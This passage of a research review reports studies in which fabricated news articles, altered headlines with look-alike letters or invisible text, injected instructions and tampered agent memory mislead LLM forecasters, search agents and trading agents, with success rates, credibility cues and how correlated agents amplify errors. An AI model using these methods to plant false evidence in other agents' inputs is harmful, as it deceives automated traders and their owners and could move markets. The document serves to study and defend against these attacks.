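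The models did receive general warnings. Zhang and Stadie told the model that the evidence might be unreliable and that it should weigh it critically, but also that it should never refuse to give a numeric answer. Lu and Zhang's better forecaster was instructed to distrust single-source reports and to change its forecast substantially only in response to concrete, confirmed developments. Five false articles about one event look like such a development, and they changed 77% of its "no" forecasts to "yes".

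The models' written explanations rarely included doubt about the false event. In Zhang and Stadie's single-retrieval forecasts, the event was the stated reason in 95% of cases, and only 6% of explanations included doubt that it had happened. For individual agents in the two larger systems, the event was the stated reason in 77% to 80% of cases, and doubt was about as rare. The single-retrieval prompt allowed only two or three sentences of explanation, which left little room to discuss sources.

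An explanation is also an imperfect guide to what produced the forecast. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested this on a forecasting model with 8 billion parameters. In 23% of cases, removing an article that had strongly influenced a forecast changed the forecast but not the reasoning. When they inserted fabricated evidence, however, its influence was missing from the reasoning only 2.9% of the time. If larger models behave similarly, an owner who reads the explanation before approving a sale of the pump maker's shares will usually see the alleged halt given as the reason, and can check it.

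Longer reasoning may not help the model itself very much. Sarfati and colleagues also made the model answer before reasoning, and its answer and confidence were mostly the same as they would have been afterward. The evidence in the prompt had already largely determined the forecast.

The AIA Forecaster's supervising model came closest to acting as a check on the false article. In 29% of attacked runs, its output noted that the event rested on a single wire report or was missing from other coverage. But the supervisor needs high confidence in a different number to override the agents, and doubt about a source seldom produces that. It overrode them in only 10 of 300 runs. When the system ran its own searches, the supervisor intervened in 15 of 180 runs, and 11 of those interventions increased the error by moving the forecast towards the false article. In all 11, the supervisor's own searches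 had returned the article.

Zhang and Stadie connect this with Yu and colleagues' (2026) finding that models answering questions can detect misleading evidence without changing their answers. In the AIA Forecaster, the gap between detection and response is at least partly due to its design. A developer could write a rule that reduces the weight of an event with only one source, but nobody has yet measured how much genuine early news such a rule would discount.

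### Two false stories that contradict each other

An attacker might want to make a forecaster indecisive instead of pushing it toward a particular prediction. Zhang and Stadie tried this on 41 stock questions by adding two false articles that supported opposite directions. A cautious analyst who read both would probably predict a small move or decline to trade.

On clean news, 68% of the models' forecasts were too small to act on, meaning below 0.5 percentage points for most one-day questions and 1.5 for most five-day ones. This share fell to 30% with one false article and 31% with two contradictory ones. The typical forecast was nearly twice as large as on clean news.

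Adding an opposing article made only the direction of the forecast uncertain. The forecast followed the first article 86% of the time when that article was alone and 44% of the time when its opposite was also present. In one case about Texas Instruments, the model predicted a rise of 0.6% without the false articles. It predicted a rise of 4.0% when an invented supply contract was listed above an invented antitrust suit, and a fall of 6.5% when the order was reversed. Order usually mattered less, with the article listed first gaining an advantage of about 9 points across all the questions. Which article the forecast followed depended mostly on the content of the two articles.

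When the models were given both articles, 83% of their 614 explanations mentioned the conflict, but none hedged on the direction. The output format probably contributed, because it allowed only a single number rather than a range. Still, a model that rated both reports equally credible could have answered close to zero.

In the AIA Forecaster, some agents sided with one article and some with the other, so their forecasts partly cancelled out. Even so, 61% of forecasts were too small to act on, still below the 76% on clean news. An owner who wants an agent to stop trading when the news is contradictory should probably program that rule in.

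### When average accuracy hides the attack

Someone who checks only how often a stock forecaster is right might never notice that false articles are steering it. Zhang and Stadie compared the forecasts with what the shares later did:

| Stock questions | Right on clean news | Right with the false article |
|---|---|---|
| All 183 | 48% | 52% |
| The 87 where the article's direction proved wrong | 50% | 15% |
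| The 96 where the article's direction proved right | 46% | 86% |

The direction of each false article was chosen without knowledge of the outcome, and it matched the later price move on 96 of the 183 questions, or 52%. The attacked forecaster mostly repeated the article's direction, so it was also right 52% of the time, and its owner was in effect trading on the attacker's guess.

This concealment depends on how accurate the forecaster was beforehand. On clean news it was right 48% of the time, no better than a coin flip, so replacing its judgement with another coin flip did not reduce its accuracy on average. If it had been right 65% of the time, the fall to 52% would have shown up in any decent record. The paradox is therefore a bigger problem for short-term stock forecasts, where few people or programs do much better than chance, than for other forecasts. In Lu and Zhang's experiment,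 the attack that pushed forecasts towards "yes" showed clearly in the average score, because "yes" was the wrong answer to 85% of the questions.

The errors gave a faint signal, since the average error in the predicted return grew by 0.27 percentage points, on returns of a few percent. The later prices used to measure these errors also came from markets in which nobody had read the false articles. If a real campaign moved the price, some of the misled forecasts would look correct for a while.

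The effect was weaker for longer forecasts. Zhang and Stadie asked for forecasts of 37 companies' shares at 7 and 30 days. A false article reversed 72% of the opposing single-retrieval forecasts at 7 days and 54% at 30 days. For the AIA Forecaster the rate fell from 53% to 38%, and for the Grok system from 95% to 39%, though the last figure is very imprecise.

They did not test why, but a likely reason is that a fine or a halted product should affect a share price almost at once. Over a month, the company's earnings and the general movement of the market matter more, and the model has other passages about those. Lu and Zhang's results by platform fit this explanation. False articles for "yes" flipped 58% of forecasts on questions from Metaculus, which tend to run longer and have more detailed rules, compared with 74% on those from Polymarket. Agents that trade over days are thus the easiest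 to mislead.

### Search agents with a correction within reach

In these forecasting tests, no article in the archive exposed the false story, so the models could not have looked up the answer. Other researchers have given agents false material on questions where the truth was available.

*FutureX* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a live forecasting benchmark, compared 25 models and agents on questions about future events and included an early test of whether fake web pages could mislead them. Lu and Zhang describe this test as five scenarios in which deep-research agents, which browse at length and write a report, received a link to a false news site. They take the results as a sign that leading commercial agents can be misled too. Five cases are too few to show how often this happens.

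Shah and Ozgur (2026) ran a much larger test in *Synthetic Web*. They generated four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, so that no model could answer from memory. An agent could search and read for up to 100 rounds. In half the runs, they placed one false article at the top of the first search results and left everything else unchanged. Several independent articles typically supported the true answer.

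With the false article present, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. Accuracy also fell for the older models, from 48.4% to 16.7% for o3 and from 39.0% to 8.4% for o1. The prompt had told the agents to be sceptical and to compare sources, but GPT-5 made about as many searches and page views per question with the false article (6.6) as without it (6.5). The agents' stated confidence stayed high. In one example, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles on the same question, including accurate ones, and still gave the false answer.

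People who used the same search tool were right 98% of the time without the false article and 93% with it. The comparison used only 50 questions from one of the worlds, and Shah and Ozgur present it only as evidence that the questions could be answered. Even so, ordinary cross-checking was clearly enough to answer most of them. So in the pump maker's case, a prompt denial from the regulator might not help an agent that has already read the false story.

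They suspect that agents treat the top result as the most trustworthy, but they tested no other position. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found that position made little difference. Deep-research agents adopted a false conclusion in 66.2% of cases when the misleading material was near the top of the results and 64.5% when it was near the bottom. Timing mattered more. Agents adopted the conclusion in 77% to 94% of cases when they met the material just before writing up their findings. An agent that reads a headline just before placing an order may be similarly susceptible, though nobody has tested this with trades.

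Agents can also go wrong on true material. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) describes tests that added accurate documents about a closely related question to what search agents could read. The agents' accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by 17.3 in the worst case, as some mistook the answer to the related question for the one they needed. Part of the weakness is therefore careless reading, which better detection of lies would not fix. Agents also differed in how often they opened the added documents. On a sample of 100 questions, Tongyi DeepResearch opened at least one in 74 runs and Gemini 3 Flash in only two, although both had seen the snippets every time.

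All these rates come from closed test environments. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) measures how often agents endorse manipulated web pages. It warns that its figures do not predict attack rates on the live web, where rankings shift and other sites compete for the same positions.

The choice of models also limits these findings. Shah and Ozgur tested only OpenAI models, the newest of which was GPT-5, from 2025. Zhang and Stadie's five models are more recent but do not include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, the most capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in autumn 2026. These models might search more persistently for a second source, which could have helped in *Synthetic Web* but would help less with a story published minutes earlier.

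## How a false report becomes a wrong trade

A false report can change an agent's forecast without changing its trade. The trade also depends on the agent's threshold for acting, the shares it already owns, and the order size it chooses. Any of these can stop the report from causing a wrong trade or make that trade more costly. Wang and Saxena provide the most detailed evidence. Their small agent changed 62% of its decisions after reading false evidence and 14% after reading injected instructions.

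### What a trading decision adds to a forecast

How an agent responds to a false report depends partly on what it holds and what it planned to buy. Suppose the report about the pump maker turns an expected rise of 1% into an expected fall of 2%. An agent that holds the shares will probably sell them, and one that was about to buy will cancel the purchase. An agent that owns no shares and had no plan to buy any may do nothing, unless its owner allows short selling (selling borrowed shares to profit from a fall).

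Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, describe a trading program in which these steps are an explicit formula. For each stock and day it computes a score:

Σ = wₚΔ + wₙs

Here Δ is the price change that a statistical model predicts for the next day, and s is the sentiment of the company's headlines, on a scale from −1 to 1, averaged over seven days. The two weights add up to 1. The program buys if Σ is above a threshold, sells short if Σ is below the negative of that threshold, and otherwise holds cash. It puts the same fraction of its capital into every trade. A false headline therefore affects the trade only if it pushes Σ across a threshold, and any resulting order is full size, however small the push.

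Averaging sentiment over several days weakens a one-day attack but prolongs its effect. In one test, Rizvani and his co-authors altered nine headlines about NVIDIA from 1 August 2024, and the day's average sentiment fell from about 0.50 to −0.89. Because that day was one of seven, the seven-day average fell by only about 0.2. But the false scores stay in that average for a week, so they can still change a trading decision several days later.

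In most trading agents, the language model makes the decision itself, with no written threshold for when to trade. Besides market data and news, Wang and Saxena's agent receives a summary of its position, its buying power and a setting for how boldly to trade. Its instructions are to follow price trends and hold one position at a time. To find the point at which it acts, researchers have to change what it reads and observe what it does.

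### False evidence and injected instructions

Wang and Saxena first recorded the agent's decision on ordinary news for each of 15 American stocks. It planned to buy five of them and do nothing about the other ten. They then added one of 25 false items to the news and ran the agent ten times for each combination of item and stock, or 3,750 runs in all. Another 3,000 runs included injected instructions. Smaller tests brought the total to about 10,000 decisions.

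| Added text | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Invented facts | 79% |
| Fake panels of technical indicators | 65% |
| Same claim from several apparent sources | 62% |
| One-sided selections of evidence | 53% |
| Slanted commentary | 51% |
| All false evidence | 62% |
| Injected instructions | 14% |

Two of the invented facts, both about serious misconduct by a senior executive, changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run. With only 15 stocks, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 78% to 100%.

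According to Wang and Saxena, the rate for injected instructions is low because an order to abandon the trading policy contradicts the agent's fixed goal, whereas a false report does not. A quarter of the instruction attacks also tried to misuse tools that this agent did not have. Excluding those attacks, the rate is 16%.

The gap may be specific to this agent and these attacks. Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, found no sign that a team of cooperating agents resisted instructions better than false evidence. Instructions hidden in social media posts moved the team to the attacker's chosen action in 30% of cases when the attacker wanted a sale and 24% when the attacker wanted a purchase. For false news articles, the rates were 22% and 19%. The differences between the two attacks are within the margin of error, and the attacks entered through different channels.

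Wang and Saxena define success broadly, but in 95% of successful runs the action itself changed, for example from doing nothing to selling. In the rest, the order size changed by at least 67 shares.

Random variation did not produce the changes either. Wang and Saxena ran the agent 150 times without adding anything, and it made its original decision every time. These runs do not show what a harmless extra news item would have done, and Zhang and Stadie found that a new genuine article changed the decision in 22% of stock forecasts. But the injected instructions were also extra text and changed only 14% of decisions, so extra text alone probably explains little of the 62%.

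The 3,750 runs make the result look more precise than it is, because they all use the prices and news of a single trading day, and ten repetitions at nearly fixed settings tend to give the same answer. Success also varied more between stocks, from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon, than between classes of false evidence.

The rates are probably too low because Wang and Saxena placed the false text under a label that marked it as adversarial. In a smaller test with 12 strong items and three stocks, the same agent changed 34% of its decisions when the items had the label and 60% when they appeared as ordinary headlines.

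### Which events changed the most decisions

A second test used 22 invented events on the same 15 stocks, with three runs for each event and stock pair. The table gives the average for each type of event and the range from its weakest to its strongest example.

| Type of event | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation and law | 67% | 29–87% |
| Management, insiders and short sellers | 64% | 44–78% |
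| Takeovers, buybacks and dividends | 58% | 40–78% |
| Options and market structure | 54% | 36–73% |
| Economic data | 49% | one event |
| Earnings and analysts | 46% | 22–71% |
| General market mood | 26% | 22–29% |

Wang and Saxena conclude that the type of event predicts success better than the class of false evidence does. This is hard to accept as a general rule because results varied widely within a single type. A rumour of export controls changed 87% of decisions and a reported securities investigation only 29%, although both are regulatory events. The low figure for general market mood is more convincing, since both of its examples did poorly and slanted commentary also came last in the first test.

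In the pairs of opposite events, good news changed more decisions than bad. An invented earnings success changed 71% of decisions, and an earnings disappointment changed 22%. A friendly takeover changed 78%, and a blocked one changed 40%. Wang and Saxena point out that the agent usually owned nothing and planned to do nothing. Good news could prompt it to buy, but when the news was bad it often had nothing to sell, so its decision stayed the same. Earnings reports rank low partly because three of the four events in that group were bad news.

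When the false events changed a decision, they usually changed it in the intended direction. Of 543 changed decisions, 474 (87%) matched the action that the false event supported, 60 were planned purchases that the agent cancelled after bad news, and nine went the opposite way. For stories about general market mood, the match rate was 52%, hardly better than chance.

The agent did check which company a story was about. When Wang and Saxena gave it false items that named a different company, it changed only 7% of its decisions, and most of those involved related businesses. A false story about the pump maker should therefore have little direct effect on agents' decisions about a bank.

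### Credibility cues

Wang and Saxena also kept an invented event the same and changed the wording around it. One report of an executive's arrest changed the agent's decision every time in its original form, but never after they removed either the source it cited or the urgent wording. Hedged wording cut success by 60% to 80%. They conclude that the agent responds more to outward signs of credibility than to the claim itself.

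The test is too narrow to support such a broad conclusion. The fall from 100% to 0% comes from one invented story about one stock, with five runs of each version. The edits also removed some information. Wang and Saxena count references to federal investigators and a trading halt as source attributions, but a trading halt is itself an event, and an arrest confirmed by investigators is a stronger claim than an arrest alone.

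The effect could also look larger than it is if the agent trades only above some threshold. The original wording may put the agent just above that threshold, and slightly weaker wording may bring the agent back below it. If the agent's output barely varies between runs, it would then go from always trading to never trading. The fall to zero shows that the removed words mattered, but not that they mattered more than the arrest.

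The result also appears to conflict with Lu and Zhang's, whose forecaster changed its forecasts by the same amount whichever publisher they named. Wang and Saxena suggest that a trading agent gives more weight to attribution than a forecaster does. Text length could also explain the difference. Lu and Zhang's articles had at least 350 words and were full of other detail, while Wang and Saxena's strongest items had about 30, so cutting a few words removed much of the evidence.

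Genuine urgent news also cites sources and sounds urgent. An agent that ignored those cues would miss real events too.

### The agent's intended action

The fake indicator panels changed 91% of the agent's decisions to do nothing, but only 12% of its decisions to buy. Wang and Saxena argue that a fake panel can create a reason to trade, but cannot overturn a decision to buy that the agent's real indicators support.

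At least part of the gap has a simpler explanation. The fake panels are described as imitating favourable readings, which give an agent that already plans to buy no reason to change its plan. The attack is then counted as a failure because the decision stays the same, so the 12% is weak evidence that such an agent can recognise fake indicators.

Invented facts showed the opposite pattern, changing the decision in 69% of cases where the agent had planned to do nothing and 100% of cases where it had planned to buy. This again fits the content of the items, since the strongest ones were bad news, which is a reason to cancel a planned purchase.

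The two groups also contain different companies. On the day of the test, the agent planned to buy shares in two oil companies and three computer hardware makers. Any difference between those companies and the other ten could have contributed to the result. Testing the same stocks on many days, when the agent's plans differed, would separate the effect of the plans from the effect of the companies.

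The agents in the pump maker example already own the shares, and these tests offer almost no evidence about such agents. When Wang and Saxena gave their agent an existing holding in five stocks, the false items never changed its decision, because it had already chosen to sell on clean news, whether the holding was in profit or at a loss. An agent that meant to keep its shares might well sell them after reading a false report, but the decision tests didn't include one.

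### Cautious settings

On average, the agent changed more of its decisions when its trading setting was more aggressive. In a test with ten false events and five stocks, it changed 70% of its decisions in the aggressive setting, 55% in the medium one and 28% in the conservative one.

The 28% average in the conservative setting combines two very different results. The false items never worked on Apple, Microsoft or NVIDIA, which the agent had planned to leave alone, but they worked 70% of the time on Amazon and Tesla, which it had planned to buy. For Tesla, that was higher than the 50% success rate in the aggressive setting. A different mix of stocks could have produced any average from 0% to 70%.

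Caution seems to keep an agent from opening a new position because of a false story, but not from abandoning a planned purchase. The test used only false events, so it doesn't show how much caution hurts an agent's trading when the news is true. An agent that never opens a position because of news would ignore true takeover reports as well as false ones.

### An older model and no contradicting reports

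Replacing GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, with a newer one reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Under five of the strongest attacks, GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of cases, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini.

The agent also never had to weigh a false report against a true one that contradicted it. In tests on three stocks, Wang and Saxena added as many as 240 other headlines to see whether they would weaken the attack, and the false item still worked every time. But those headlines repeated a dozen general statements about the market, and none was about the company. They left testing with genuine contradicting reports to future work.

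How much this matters depends on how soon the agent trades. The test resembles the situation of an agent that trades within minutes, before anyone has issued a denial. An agent that trades once a day might find a denial by evening, though Shah and Ozgur's results suggest that reading it might not be enough.

### What the changed trades cost

Wang and Saxena measured the effect in money by running the agent day by day on two months of historical prices for six stocks. Each account had $10,000 of its own and could borrow another $10,000. Orders filled at the next opening price.

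A single false item made little difference. The average account finished $30 higher after a false reason to buy and $125 higher after a false reason to sell. In a persistent campaign, each false reason to buy led the agent to place orders worth $16,000 to $17,000, about 80% of its buying power.

The effect of such a campaign on the owner's wealth depended mainly on how the share price moved afterward. Accounts whose agents read false reasons to buy finished $1,309 ahead of the clean accounts on average. Micron contributed a gain of $4,904, and without it the average would have been $590. The Apple account lost $698. Accounts whose agents read false reasons to sell finished $309 behind on average, mostly because they missed rises in stocks the agents would otherwise have held.

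A manipulated account can therefore still make a profit, and an owner who looked only at the final balance would have seen a good result for the two months. The false buying campaign also increased risk, with the largest fall from an account's peak growing by 7.9 percentage points on average.

Na and colleagues found a similar gap between changed decisions and losses. They replaced one day's decision with the one made under attack and recalculated the final value of a $100,000 account. Their most successful attack, which required access to the last agent in the team, changed 97% of decisions, yet the median effect of a successful attack was zero dollars.

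The $16,000 figure depends on the size of the account. The average agent account at Robinhood holds less than about $3,600, so a trade of 80% of that would be under $2,900. Wang and Saxena multiply $16,000 by the number of agents on a feed, which gives $16 million for a thousand agents. This assumes that every agent sees the item and acts on it. If 280 of the thousand act, as in the earlier example, and each trades $2,900, the total is about $800,000.

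### Altered headlines

Rizvani and colleagues studied an attacker, such as a dishonest editor, who can change a genuine headline rather than only publish a new story. They altered headlines in two ways that a human reader would not notice. The first replaces letters in a company's name with identical-looking letters from another alphabet, so the program no longer connects the headline with the company. The second adds invisible text that makes good news appear bad to the program.

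Replacing letters mostly keeps true news from the program, while invisible text gives it false evidence that only the program reads. Both disguises differ from the pump maker story, which a person can read and check.

Their program followed ten large American stocks for 14 months, starting with $1 million. FinBERT, a small language model trained to judge the sentiment of financial text, scored the headlines, and the formula above determined the trades. On clean headlines the program earned 19.2%, compared with 7.9% when it traded on price forecasts alone.

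The researchers then ran a separate attack for each stock on each day with news, altering only that day's headlines about that stock. The letter substitution broke the link to the company for 99% of headlines, and the invisible text reversed the sentiment of 66%. Letter substitution lowered the final return by an average of 3.7 percentage points, and invisible text lowered it by 3.2. In the worst case, an attack on Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024, the return fell by 17.7 points, which removed nearly all the profit. That figure covers the whole 14 months, although it is described in the paper's abstract as a loss of annual return. An attack on NVIDIA headlines on 29 February raised the return by 4.6 points.

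A single day can matter this much because one changed trade alters the cash available for the next, and the differences accumulate for more than a year. The loss is hard to attribute to the falsehood alone for the same reason. If the clean run was unusually profitable by chance, almost any early change to its trades would tend to lower the final return. Comparing the attacks with harmless changes to a single trade would show how much of the loss comes from the false content.

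The effect also depended on the model. The letter substitution changed the return by an average of only 0.5 percentage points when OpenAI's o3 replaced FinBERT, and by 2.0 points when GPT-5 did. But o3 earned less than FinBERT on clean news, with a return of 16.8%, so an owner who chose it for protection would give up some return in months without an attack.

Rizvani and his co-authors also surveyed 27 people who work in financial technology. About 70% said that using AI for news-driven trading decisions or sentiment analysis was at least somewhat common in their industry, and 24 of the 27 thought it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated news could cause a wrong trade. The sample was small, and the researchers invited the participants themselves.

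### Replaced news and false Bitcoin stories

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) replaced the news about selected stocks with false reports of crises and breakthroughs. Their agents traded about 100 stocks from the Nasdaq-100 index for one month, starting with $5,000 and paying no fees. One agent, which chose its own tools and sources, earned 7.8% without news, 11.6% with genuine news and 5.3% with false news.

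The false news thus reduced the agent's return by 6.3 points. The agent would have lost about 3.8 of those points if it had simply received no news, and the false stories account for the other 2.5. A campaign that adds false stories without removing the true ones might do less damage.

A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.8% with false news. Yan and colleagues describe this as close to what it earned without an attack and credit the fixed design. However, in their other tests, this type of agent earned 0.9% and 1.0% without an attack, so the comparison does not show that the design protected it. The agent did take smaller risks. It had 27% of its capital invested on average, compared with 69% for the agent that chose its own tools, and never put more than about 19% in one stock.

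The researchers also tampered with the agents' internal records, which requires access that a publisher of false news does not have. Some of those attacks were far more destructive. The fixed-sequence agent lost 61% of its money when it was given false information about its own holdings, while the same kind of attack raised the other agent's return from 7.8% to 9.8%.

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that searches a news archive and keeps a memory of earlier days. The researchers added false Bitcoin news every day for 60 days in 2023 and used the agent's reactions to choose later attacks. On 16 of the 60 days (26.67%), the agent made a different decision than it did without the false news. False reports made up 69% of the items it retrieved, but this figure is not comparable with the exposure rates given earlier, which are shares of runs.

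That attack also changed the agent's instructions to encourage biases such as overconfidence. Without that change, the success rate was 23.33%, or 14 days. The two-day difference is too small to mean much, but the lower figure better reflects the effect of false news alone.

The returns again depended heavily on luck. The clean agent earned 23.5%, and the attack reduced this to 22.3%, but three weaker attacks raised the return to between 39.9% and 52.7%. When Liu and colleagues gave the agent a summary of recent and similar past price movements, the attack changed 18.33% of decisions. The drop of five days out of 60 is encouraging but far from conclusive.

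### Why the rates differ

| Study | How false material enters | Model and market | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | One item added directly to the news | GPT-4o-mini; 15 US stocks on one day | 62% of decisions changed |
| Na and colleagues | One in ten news articles replaced | GPT-4.1 team; four US stocks and Bitcoin, early 2026 | 19–22% moved to the attacker's target |
| Liu and colleagues | Daily items in a searchable archive, plus changed instructions | Agent with memory; Bitcoin, 60 days in 2023 | 27% of decisions changed |
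| Rizvani and colleagues | Genuine headlines altered on one day | FinBERT and a price model; ten US stocks, 14 months | Return down 3–4 points on average, 17.7 at worst |
| Yan and colleagues | News about selected stocks replaced | Agent that chooses its tools; Nasdaq-100 stocks, one month | Return of 5.3% instead of 11.6% |

The definition of success explains only a small part of the gap between 62% and roughly 20%. Na and colleagues count a decision as a success only if it matches the attacker's target action. In Wang and Saxena's test of invented events, 55% of decisions changed in some way and 48% changed to the intended action. Na and colleagues also exclude days on which the team already planned the target action, which raises their rate because those days could never count as successes.

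How the false item reaches the model probably matters more. Wang and Saxena's agent always read the item, and no other report about the company contradicted it. Na and colleagues kept nine genuine articles for every false one, and several agents processed the news before the final decision. The studies also differ in model, market and period, so nobody can say how much each factor contributes. For a real trading agent, the 62% is best read as the rate once a strong false item has reached the model. It doesn't account for how likely the item is to get there.

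### What replayed prices cannot show

All the financial results use historical prices from markets where nobody had read the false reports. An agent that sells the pump maker's shares in such a test gets a price that the false report hasn't affected. In a real campaign, other misled agents would be selling too, so the agent might get a much lower price, and it might still be out of the market when the price recovered after a denial. The tests could therefore understate a victim's losses, or overstate them if people who know the story is false buy quickly enough to keep the price steady.

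The agent's next decision would also change in a real market. With replayed prices, the market data soon suggest that nothing has happened, so the agent has a reason to return to its original plan. In a real market, the first sales could push the price down, and a trend-following agent would then see a fall that seemed to confirm the false report.

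## Why many agents make the same mistake

One misled agent with a few thousand dollars has almost no effect on a share price. The false report about the pump maker can move the price only if many agents act on it at about the same time, and that depends on what they share, such as a news source, a search index or a model.

Agents that share a news feed receive the same items, so a false report is available to all of them unless the feed's operator rejects it. A shared search index is easier to overlook, because an owner may think the agent searches the whole web. Agents that send similar queries to the same index get similar results, even if they run on different models. As mentioned earlier, Zhang and Stadie found that the choice of model did not detectably affect how often a single search returned the planted article.

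Two copies of one model that have the same instructions and holdings and read the same news will usually make the same decision. Models from different companies may also react alike, because their developers train them on much of the same text.

Wide searching makes agents find the same articles even when they share none of these things. The two multi-agent systems that Zhang and Stadie rebuilt each found the planted stock article in about 90% of runs. If two agents each find an article 90% of the time, both must find it at least 80% of the time. The single-search system found it in only 17% of runs, and two agents with that rate might never both find it at the same time.

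### How correlation shrinks a crowd

Suppose N forecasters each predict the pump maker's share price, and each prediction has a random error with variance σ² (the average squared error). The correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of the N forecasts then has an error variance of:

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

The variance of the summed errors contains N terms of σ², one for each forecaster, and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by N² gives the formula. As N grows, the second term inside the brackets shrinks towards zero, but the first stays the same.

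The effective number of forecasters is the number of independent ones whose average would be equally accurate:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.3, a thousand forecasters count as 1,000 / 300.7, or about 3.3 independent ones. Ten forecasters count as 2.7, so the other 990 add very little.

In a market, the agents' combined error matters more than their average error. If a thousand agents make independent errors of similar size, most of the errors cancel, and the typical total is about 32 times one agent's error (√1,000). If the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.3 (ρ = 0.3), the typical total is about 548 times one agent's error, or 17 times the total for independent errors.

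The formulas use the same correlation for every pair of agents. Real agents probably form clusters, such as all the customers of one assistant, with high correlation inside each cluster and less between clusters. The formulas also describe random errors that are zero on average. A campaign pushes every agent it reaches in one direction, and averaging doesn't remove that push even if ρ is zero.

### Shared exposure and shared reactions

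A second example separates the effect of the news source from that of the model. Suppose an agent has a 15% chance of reading a false story and, if it does, a 75% chance of making the wrong trade. On average, about 11% of agents (0.15 × 0.75) make the wrong trade.

If a thousand agents find stories independently, about 112 of them err on each false story, and the number is nearly always between 90 and 135. If they all use one feed, 85% of false stories cause no errors, and the other 15% cause about 750 each. The average error rate is still 11%, but the correlation between two agents' errors rises to 0.72.

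The table adds agents that share a model, under the strict assumption that a story convinces either every agent that reads it or none. The last two rows raise exposure to 90%, as in the systems that search widely. They keep the 75% rate for comparison, although those systems usually changed their forecasts less often.

| Exposure | What the agents share | Agents that err | Correlation | Effective number out of 1,000 |
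|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Nothing | About 11% on every story | 0 | 1,000 |
| 15% | Source | 75% on 15% of stories, otherwise none | 0.72 | 1.4 |
| 15% | Model | 15% on 75% of stories, otherwise none | 0.04 | 23 |
| 15% | Source and model | All on 11% of stories, otherwise none | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | Source | 75% on 90% of stories, otherwise none | 0.23 | 4.3 |
| 90% | Model | 90% on 75% of stories, otherwise none | 0.69 | 1.4 |

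When exposure to a false story is low, sharing a news source makes agents err together far more than sharing a model does. The model matters more when exposure is high, because nearly every agent reads the story anyway and the outcome depends on whether it convinces them.

The first four rows all have the same average error rate. If a study reports only that rate, readers can't tell whether wrong trades occur steadily, a few at a time, or occasionally, with many agents making them at once.

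### Why a public report can get too much weight

In *Social Value of Public Information*, Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin (2002) showed that sensible people can rely on a public report more than its accuracy justifies. In their model, each person wants to be close to both the truth and what everyone else does. A trader who plans to sell next week is in roughly this position, because the company's real value and the price other traders will pay both matter.

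Each person sees one public signal, which everybody sees, and one private signal. The weight that each person gives the public signal is:

α / (α + β(1 − r))

Here α is the precision of the public signal, meaning 1 divided by the variance of its error, and β is the precision of the private signal. The parameter r runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the person cares about matching others compared with being right. When r = 0, the weight on the public signal is α/(α + β), which gives the best estimate of the truth. This weight increases as r rises.

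Traders give the public signal extra weight because they have to guess what other people will do. A trader can't see other people's private signals but knows that they have all seen the public one, so the public signal is more useful for predicting their actions than for estimating the company's value.

Suppose a false public report implies that the pump maker is worth 30% less, while each trader's private information implies no change. Traders believe the two signals are equally precise, so α = β = 1. Traders who care only about the truth (r = 0) give the report a weight of one half and lower their valuation by 15%. At r = 0.5, the weight is two thirds and the reduction is 20%. At r = 0.8, the weight is five sixths and the reduction is 25%.

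It is unclear whether trading agents reason about one another in this way. An agent instructed to follow price trends copies other traders to some extent, but it reacts to trades they have already made. A simpler case of the formula may fit small retail agents better. If an agent has no information about the company beyond the public news, β is zero and the agent puts all the weight on the public signal, whatever the value of r.

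The people in the model also know how precise the public signal is. An agent that reads a planted story misjudges its precision, because it treats the story as ordinary news when the story contains no information about the company.

### Whether different models fall for the same stories

If models from different companies were misled by different stories, owners' use of different assistants would make their agents less likely to make the same mistake. Wang and Saxena gave four models from three companies the test described earlier for GPT-4o-mini, which compares labelled items with ordinary headlines. They used the 12 false items that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini, and each model made 108 decisions in each format.

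| Model | Company | Decisions changed, labelled | Decisions changed, ordinary headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | OpenAI | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed immune to the items when they were labelled, but not once the label was removed. The items also moved from the end of the news to the beginning, so the label may not explain the whole change. Still, anyone who had run only the labelled test would have wrongly concluded that agents using this model would not make the same mistake as other agents.

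All four models are vulnerable to these items, but they don't necessarily fail on the same ones. Claude changed 46% of its decisions and Gemini 72%, so both could have changed together in between 18% and 46% of trials. If their errors were unrelated, that overlap would be about 33%.

Another of Wang and Saxena's tests suggests that models that are similarly vulnerable on average can have different weaknesses. Five strong attacks changed 44% of GPT-4o's decisions, close to the 45% already given for GPT-5. Invented facts changed 93% of GPT-4o's decisions but only 43% of GPT-5's, while a fake panel of technical indicators changed none of GPT-4o's and 60% of GPT-5's. The test used only one such panel and five stocks, so the gap for panels could be specific to that example.

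Lu and Zhang tested whether an attacker needs to know which model a forecaster uses. They had Qwen2.5-7B write the false articles and gave them to a forecaster built on Hermes-3, a version of Meta's Llama. Five articles moved 76% of its "no" forecasts to "yes", compared with 74% when the forecaster also used Qwen. After subtracting the effect of balanced articles, the figures were 45 and 44 percentage points. The average probability moved 13 points for Hermes and 18 for Qwen. The two forecasters used the same search procedure and both models are small, so the result may not hold for more varied systems.

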